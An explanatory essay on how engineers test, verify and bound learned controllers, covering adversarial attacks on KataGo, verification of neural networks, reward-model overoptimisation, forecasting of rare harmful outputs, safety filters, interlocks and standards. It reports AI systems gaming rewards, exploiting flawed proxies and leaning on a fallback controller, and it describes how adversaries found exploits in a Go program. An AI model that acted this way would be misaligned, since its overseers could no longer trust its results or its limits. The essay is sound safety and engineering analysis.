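Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. For large *n* it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the policy probably fails less than 3 times in 1,000. Ten successful discharges on a tokamak, about as many as Xing and colleagues reported for their policy on EXL-50U, would leave a failure rate of up to 26 per cent plausible.

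For a plant that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours. To show that a controller fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take 342 years on one plant or nearly three and a half years on a hundred identical plants. If a single failure occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours. Aircraft designers commonly aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take a thousand times as long to demonstrate this way.

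Even these figures hold only if the policy stays the same, the trials are independent and the test conditions match those in use. Consecutive hours during one mild summer are hardly independent, and an engineer who retrains the policy has to start counting again. A simulator can supply the hours easily, as Loon's did, but the bound then applies only to failures in the simulator.

Engineers can find a fault much faster if they know which conditions to test, but the difficulty is thinking of those conditions. Suppose a controller fails half the time under a certain combination of weather and demand, which occurs in one hour out of 10,000. An ordinary test of 3,000 hours has only about a 26 per cent chance of including that combination. If the engineers create it deliberately, five trials have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

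### A weakness that ordinary play did not expose

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

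The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. Wang's team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and KataGo remained about as strong as before.

When the team repeated the attack on this protected version, training produced a different trick. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving it open to capture. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, far more than it needed to play at a superhuman level, the adversary won 72 per cent of the time.

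Neither adversary played Go well, and both lost to human amateurs. KataGo's wins over strong opponents were good evidence of how it would play against similar opponents, but they do not normally play in the bizarre way that exposed the fault. Wang and colleagues had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its long training against itself should have uncovered the easy exploits and taught it to resist them. Yet once human experts knew the ring trick, they could use it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

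KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an adversary adapted from an earlier one used a variation on the ring and still won 56 per cent of its games against a KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move. The lower rate suggests that the extra training helped, but it did not remove the weakness.

Most controllers do not face an opponent that searches for their weak points, and a fault that appears only after a long series of contrived moves may never matter in a cooling plant. The result is more worrying where someone might attack the plant, or where another learning controller shares it and might exploit the first one's mistakes. Engineers can also use the same method to train a program to find conditions in which their own controller fails. Any failures it finds are useful, but a search that finds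 none is weaker evidence of safety because it may have missed some. Wang's team, for example, needed a second round of training to find the ring trick.

### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, and nobody has to guess how the policy works. For example, an engineer might prove that a thermostat never fires the boiler above 25 degrees, even if they know nothing else about how the thermostat behaves.

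Proofs about neural networks are hard because there are so many cases to check. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such a network against a stated property is NP-complete. No known method for NP-complete problems stays fast in the worst case as the problems grow. The team's program, Reluplex, still proved useful properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the program could rule out most of them without checking each one.

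Newer tools save time by calculating a range that is sure to contain the network's output, but this range can be too wide. If part of a network computes *x* − *x* for an *x* between −1 and 1, a program that tracks only ranges will give a range of −2 to 2, although the result is always zero. Tools such as α,β-CROWN use tighter bounds and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are inconclusive. They can check some networks with millions of parameters, typically for small changes to a given input.

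Whether a controller is safe also depends on how the plant responds, so engineers need a proof that covers the closed loop of controller and plant. Many control systems are hybrid: they combine continuous motion with switching, as when a thermostat turns a boiler on and off. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it will ever reach a given condition. This is because even fairly simple hybrid systems can simulate a computer, and no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Some systems are still tractable, and engineers can easily prove, for example, that a simple water tank will not overflow.

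For harder systems, programs calculate a region that is sure to contain every state the plant could reach within a fixed time. If the region contains no dangerous states, the plant is safe for that time. If it does contain one, the plant may be able to reach it, or the region may be too large. Suppose each step of the calculation makes the region 0.1 per cent too wide and nothing corrects the error. The Lausanne controller acted 10,000 times a second, so after one second the region would be about 22,000 times too wide. A strongly stabilising controller pulls nearby states together, which can offset some of this growth, so such proofs succeed for some systems and not for others.

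A proof covers only the property and plant model that the engineers wrote down. A proof that the Lausanne controller kept the current in every coil within its limit would not have revealed the strain that worried the physicists.

### What researchers can forecast

Researchers have had more success forecasting how far a known kind of problem will go. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a language model is optimised for a flawed measure of quality. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large scoring network in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller networks to imitate it and used these as the flawed measures.

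In the simplest procedure, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and his colleagues measured the strength of this selection by *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure of how far the selected answers differ from the model's ordinary ones. The gain in the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Here is the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

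| Answers compared (n) | Strength of selection (d) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

With these values, comparing 22,000 answers is no better than comparing six, although the winner's proxy score keeps rising. A similar curve fitted the results for reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of *d* in place of the second *d*. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy network, so researchers could estimate how a larger proxy would behave. The curves show roughly when further optimisation starts to do harm, but not which flaw the language model will exploit. Fitting them also requires some measurements of the true score, which don't exist for an unwritten requirement such as the Lausanne coils' strain.

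In 2025, Jones and colleagues published a method for forecasting rare behaviour. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, each query has some probability of producing a given harmful response, and the highest probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10 million will have a 1 in 100 chance. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to samples up to a thousand times larger. Hydrologists use similar reasoning to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

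The method could in principle work for a controller if engineers recorded how close each run came to failure, for example by measuring the smallest distance between the plasma and the wall. But the sampled runs have to represent later use. KataGo's ordinary games would not have revealed the relevant trend, because no player in them was trying to set up the ring.

The survey describes other partial successes. One group gave small models extra training on a task and measured how this changed the point at which the ability to do it appeared. They used the pattern to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability without extra training. Another group used measurements taken during training to predict later reward hacking. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, their method ranked the two correctly about 82 per cent of the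 time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for warning signs inside networks comes from researchers who already knew what had happened when they looked for the signs.

All of these methods also require someone to name the behaviour beforehand, so Baker and colleagues could not have used them to discover that players in a game of hide-and-seek might ride on boxes.

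### Selected stories and careless designers

The published cases are little help in estimating how often surprises occur. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts because they were surprising, and did not count the projects in which nothing unusual happened. The accounts could have come from 100 projects, which would make surprises common, or from 100,000, which would make them very rare. The collection largely leaves out tests that researchers stage to see whether an AI system will misbehave, which makes it a better record of ordinary research, but the total number of projects is still unknown.

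Unexpected behaviour could also be under-reported. A company whose controller damages a customer's equipment may prefer to keep quiet, whereas a researcher whose simulated robot cheats gains an amusing story. Some exploits must also go unnoticed, because they produce high scores and nobody has a reason to investigate. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI, but their accounts alone cannot establish how often it occurs.

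Careless design partly explains these cases, and more careful designers would certainly have fewer surprises. Anyone who asked what would happen in a simulated space without walls might have expected players to run away, and rewarding a boat each time it hits the same target encourages it to circle. The engineers who forgot the wear on actuator *b* could have found their mistake with a simple calculation by hand.

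D'Amour's 50 classifiers came from one training process and still failed to different degrees, which carelessness does not explain. KataGo's defenders knew about the ring and trained against it, but a variation of the attack still worked. In Lausanne, the people who knew about the strain had not designed the learning system. A solution also looks more obvious once someone has seen it. The rule that made box-riding possible was written in the simulator, but the researchers who put it there did not foresee that agents would ride boxes.

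Engineers could test the sceptic's claim by writing down, before each training run, how they expect the policy to solve the task. They would then publish how every prediction compared with the result, including those that were right. If careful teams were rarely wrong, the sceptic would have a good case. The records would also give the total number of runs, which is missing from the collected stories.

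## Limiting and monitoring a controller whose solution is unknown

Engineers can limit a learned controller's commands, or the conditions the plant may reach, without predicting how the controller will do its task. Within those limits, the controller can use any strategy. A fuse similarly protects a house's wiring from excess current, even if the appliance drawing it was invented after the fuse was fitted.

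One kind of bound removes certain commands before the controller can choose them. In Luo's cooling system, fixed rules cut about 10 million combinations of settings to 100,000. But a fixed bound must be safe in the plant's most dangerous condition. Under such a bound, a pump that fills a tank could never run, because no speed is safe when the tank is full. A safety filter avoids this problem because its limit changes with the state of the plant.

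### A safety filter for a tank

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each command and changes or blocks any that would break a stated limit. Suppose the level *x* of liquid in a tank must stay below 10. The controller sets the inflow *u*, so the level changes at the rate

x′ = u

The filter passes any command that satisfies

u ≤ 0.5 (10 − x)

and reduces any larger command to this value. At a level of 8, it allows an inflow of 1. If the policy requests 0.4, the tank gets 0.4. If the policy requests 3, the tank gets 1.

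To see why the tank can never fill, write *h* for the remaining room, 10 − x. The room shrinks at the rate *u*, so the filter ensures that

h′ ≥ −0.5 h

and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−0.5t)

which is always above zero. Starting from 8, the level can be no higher than 9.26 after two units of time and 9.99 after ten. Nothing in this argument depends on how the policy chooses its commands, so it holds equally for a neural network, a PID controller or a person at a dial. Control engineers call *h* a control barrier function. For plants with many variables, they use similar inequalities and have a program find the permitted command closest to the one the policy requested.

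The proof assumes that the filter recalculates its limit continuously. If the filter instead holds each command for a time T, the room can shrink to 1 − 0.5T times its previous value between checks. Some room is then certain to remain only if T is below 2. With T = 3, the filter would allow an inflow of 1 at a level of 8, and the level would reach 11 before the next check.

Engineers also have to decide whether to train the policy with the filter in place. If they add it afterwards, its changes to the commands may take the plant into conditions that were absent from training. If they train with it, the policy may come to depend on it. At a level of 8, requests for 1, 3 and 100 all produce an inflow of 1 and earn the same reward, so training does not favour moderate requests over extreme ones. The resulting policy could overflow the tank if the filter were removed, even if it had behaved perfectly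 until then.

### Sensors, models and lists of hazards

If the level sensor reads 2 units low, it shows 8 when the tank is full, so the filter still allows an inflow of 1 and the level can keep rising towards 12. The proof still holds for the sensor's reading, which never reaches 10, but not for the actual level.

Engineers can allow for this error by building in a margin:

u ≤ 0.5 (10 − 2 − reading)

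Keeping the measured level below 8 keeps the true level below 10 even if the sensor reads 2 units low. But if the sensor is accurate, the controller can never fill the tank beyond 8, so a fifth of the capacity goes unused. The margin also protects only against errors of up to 2 units, which a sensor that drifts by 0.01 units a day would reach in 200 days.

The filter also depends on an accurate plant model. Suppose the engineers left a second pipe out of the model, and this pipe adds liquid at a rate of 0.5. If the controller can only add liquid, the filter closes the controller's valve when the tank is full, but the tank still overflows.

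Finally, the filter protects only against the hazards that engineers have listed. A policy could wear out the valve by opening and closing it every second without breaking the limit on the level. If nobody thinks of valve wear, it will be missing from both the reward and the filter.

### Interlocks and fallback controllers

An interlock is a simple device that shuts down part of a plant when the plant reaches a limit, whatever the controller commands. A float switch that cuts off the tank's pump at a level of 9.5 would protect against the faulty sensor, because it does not use the sensor's reading. The filter would allow an inflow of at most 1.25 at that point, so if the pump took 0.2 time units to stop, the level would reach no more than 9.75.

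This protection depends on the interlock being independent of the filter. Suppose the filter fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the interlock once in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 times. But if both use the same sensor, and that sensor is wrong once in 500 times, they fail together at least once in 500 times.

A shutdown can be expensive, so engineers may prefer to hand control to a simpler controller they understand. This fallback has to take over while it can still prevent the harm. If it needs half a time unit to stop the inflow, and the inflow can be as high as 2, the level can rise by 1 before the inflow stops, so the fallback has to take over at a level of 9 or lower. An automatic switch avoids relying on a person under pressure. The X-15's pilot could have switched off the adaptive controller that later broke up his aircraft,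 but he appears to have forgotten.

A policy can also learn to use its fallback as part of its strategy. The StarCraft units that ran out of their area did well because the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. Engineers who train a policy with a fallback therefore need to make sure the policy is not rewarded for what the fallback achieves.

### Operator rules on simulated power grids

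In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) measured how several kinds of limit affect learned controllers for simulated power grids. They designed the tests with companies that run real grids. A controller must keep a grid working for a month, in five-minute steps, while demand changes and lines go out of service. It can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines, generators and consumers connect at a substation.

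A substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 55 possible changes of this kind. On the larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000. The researchers therefore ranked a sample of the changes by how long the grid kept working after each one, and let the policy use only the best. At the easiest level of the smallest grid, the policy could use 50 changes instead of 209. A ranking like this can exclude a change that does badly alone but would help in a sequence.

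The team also added two rules based on what human operators do. Under the idle rule, the controller makes no changes while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. Under the recovery rule, it uses these periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time. Under both rules, the learned policy acts only when a line exceeds the threshold. The table gives the average share of the month that the grid survived with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

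| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With the idle rule | With the recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with unplanned line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The rules helped PPO on every grid, even though policies with rules generally completed fewer training steps within the 48-hour limit. The idle rule also improved a second method, DQN, from 0.07 to 0.86 on the smallest grid. But every method kept the larger grids working for less than a third of the month on average, so the rules did not make these policies fit for use.

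This arrangement reverses the usual roles of a learned controller and its fallback. Simple rules control the grid when little can go wrong, which prevents needless changes. The learned policy takes over when a line is close to overloading, which is when a mistake would do the most damage.

Marchesini and colleagues also tried constrained training, which attaches a price to breaking a limit. In its simplest form, training maximises

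average return − λ (average cost − τ)

where the cost counts violations during a run, τ is the permitted amount, and training raises the price λ when the average cost is too high. Unlike a filter, this method does not block any command. It also controls only an average. A policy that causes ten overloads in half of its runs and none in the others meets an average limit of five, although half of its runs contain twice as many.

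The constrained version of PPO controlled the smallest grid poorly and often broke its limits. Its overloads were more severe than those of the policies trained without constraints. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task hard to learn. They tested only one constrained algorithm on one grid, so other methods may do better. But the result shows that including a limit in training does not guarantee that the policy will respect it.

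### A drifting sensor in a simulated sawmill

A filter can fail when a sensor is faulty, so a person or another system has to notice the fault. RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested whether AI agents could do this in a simulated sawmill. According to the trade publication Elektroniktidningen, the agents monitored a kiln for drying timber, diagnosed faults and requested actions within set limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the AI models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm going off.

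The limits on the agents' actions did not prevent the damage. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the publication that an agent's tools determine how much it can see and how much harm it can do. The report does not name the models or give the number RISE tested. It also does not compare them with human operators or a conventional fault detector, so the trial is evidence of a weakness in the agents but not of whether they perform better or worse than either alternative.

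Feedback can make a drifting sensor particularly hard to notice. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads 2 degrees low, it will keep the room at 22 while the display shows 20. If the sawmill's kiln used the faulty sensor in the same way, the humidity reading by itself would have looked normal.

A second measurement can reveal the fault. Luo's cooling controller could compensate for the faulty sensor inside a chiller because another sensor measured the water in the main pipe. In a kiln, an operator could weigh a sample of the timber to estimate how much water it still holds. If two measurements disagree, an operator can tell that there is a fault but not which measurement is wrong, so critical equipment often has three sensors.

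RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, including what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees may be normal in a kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system. Such descriptions should help an agent recognise an absurd value, but they may help less with slow drift, because readings can stay within a reasonable range long after they have become wrong. The work is part of OTTO, a project funded by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. The project runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's page *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

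### Release in stages

Engineers can also limit the damage from an unknown strategy by giving the controller authority gradually. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes how the oil company Aramco and the equipment maker Yokogawa did this at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several reinforcement learning agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit absorbs the gases with a chemical called amine and uses a lot of steam.

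Yokogawa built a detailed simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and tested how they handled disturbances and operating limits. It then introduced them to the unit one part at a time. Finally, it connected the agents to the plant's existing control system and left the safety functions and interlocks intact.

According to the companies' preliminary results, the agents reduced amine and steam use by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent. The companies also say that operators report steadier running and fewer manual interventions. The article does not explain how they made the comparison. It also says that the agents can adapt to situations that their training did not explicitly include. Good performance in ordinary running is not enough evidence for this, because policies that behave alike in familiar conditions can behave very differently in others. The interlocks reduce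 the risk only from the hazards they cover.

At Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, an AI system recommends settings, and operators review them and decide whether to adjust the plant. Its models combine machine learning with equations for the chemistry and heat of the process, and draw on more than a million simulations run in advance. When the raw material changes, the system recommends new operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 per cent after the company introduced a dashboard with the recommendations in late 2024. The product stayed within its specifications. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the dashboard from the effects of other changes at the plant.

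The operators who review each change can recognise hazards nobody wrote down. But they may also reject a good idea, as Loon's engineers did when they overrode the first zig-zag, or approve a bad one because their instruments show the same faulty data that the model uses. Evonik is developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. If operators then stop reviewing each change, explicit limits will have to prevent the mistakes that operators catch now.

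### Official guidance and technical standards

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, among them the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and its four principles are to understand AI's risks, examine whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

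Much of the guidance concerns cyberattacks and the protection of data, but several recommendations apply directly to learned controllers:

- Operators should consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI.
- They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set the thresholds for this change.
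- Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, move to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then continue in production.
- Operators should log the inputs and outputs of the AI components and know what safe behaviour looks like, so that they can recognise a departure from it.

The agencies also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

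Human oversight is harder to arrange than it may appear from this list, as CISA and its partners acknowledge. When AI controls equipment directly, a problem may escalate before operators notice it. Nobody could approve the 10,000 sets of commands a second that the Lausanne network issued, so people can only set limits beforehand and respond to alarms. Heavy reliance on AI can also erode the manual skills that operators need when it fails. Operators may therefore be less able to run a plant by hand after a learned controller has run it well for years.

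The agencies advise operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults, because when faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal hours, and a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000. In 10,000 hours, the monitor gives about 100 false alarms and one real one. Operators who check every alarm will find nothing wrong about 99 per cent of the time, and may reasonably become less attentive.

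The guidance is voluntary, and it notes that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure and that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, deals more directly with industrial equipment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The report covers AI inside a protective system, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional protective systems, such as the tank's float switch, that guard equipment under AI control.

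The report restates an established order for reducing risk. Engineers should first design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and finally inform users. For the tank, they might choose a supply that holds too little liquid to overfill it, then add the float switch, and finally warn operators that the sensor can drift. Designing the hazard out helps most when the controller's strategy is unknown, because no sequence of commands can draw more liquid than the supply contains.

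ISO/IEC also point out that existing functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some forbid its use. They warn that continued learning makes earlier tests less reliable, because the system's behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. Continued learning can also make a model worse at handling rare but critical conditions, because data from ordinary operation comes to dominate what it learns from.

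The two bodies are preparing a more detailed series, TS 22440, to follow the report. According to BSI, the British standards organisation, a joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing the series. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards organisation, says the first part sets requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give application examples. Its comment period as a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

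### Do tight limits remove the useful surprises too?

Some limits reduce a controller's performance. A rule that a balloon must always move towards its destination would have prevented Loon's record-setting zig-zag. Google accepted smaller energy savings when it restricted its autonomous cooling system to a narrower operating range.

Limits on results generally leave a controller more room to find new methods than limits on individual commands. In Luo's cooling plant, the temperature limit applied to the water in the main pipe rather than to the chiller's setting, so the controller could still correct for the faulty sensor.

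Limits can also improve performance. The operators' rules did so on the simulated grids, partly because the policy no longer had to learn when to leave a healthy grid alone. The successful policies still made many changes to the grid's layout when lines were close to overloading.

Even a rough limit can keep much of the benefit. In the earlier example with two actuators, the customary method cost 100 and the optimiser's heavy use of *b* cost 148 with wear included. If engineers cap the amount that *b* can supply, any cap between zero and about 6.1 units gives a lower true cost than the customary method. A cap of 2 units reduces the cost to 73, close to the minimum of 69. A small departure from the customary method brings most of the benefit here, but that isn't true of every solution, since a balloon that completes a quarter of a zig-zag has only moved in the wrong direction.

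The objection is harder to answer when the hazard is unknown. A limit on results protects only against harms that someone has listed. Keeping the controller close to customary practice can also protect against unlisted ones, since the plant has survived that practice for years. But it excludes anything unfamiliar, including improvements. If damage builds up slowly enough for engineers to see it, they can loosen such a limit in small steps and inspect the equipment after each one. An outright ban, such as removing the Lausanne coils from the network's control, would not allow this gradual loosening.
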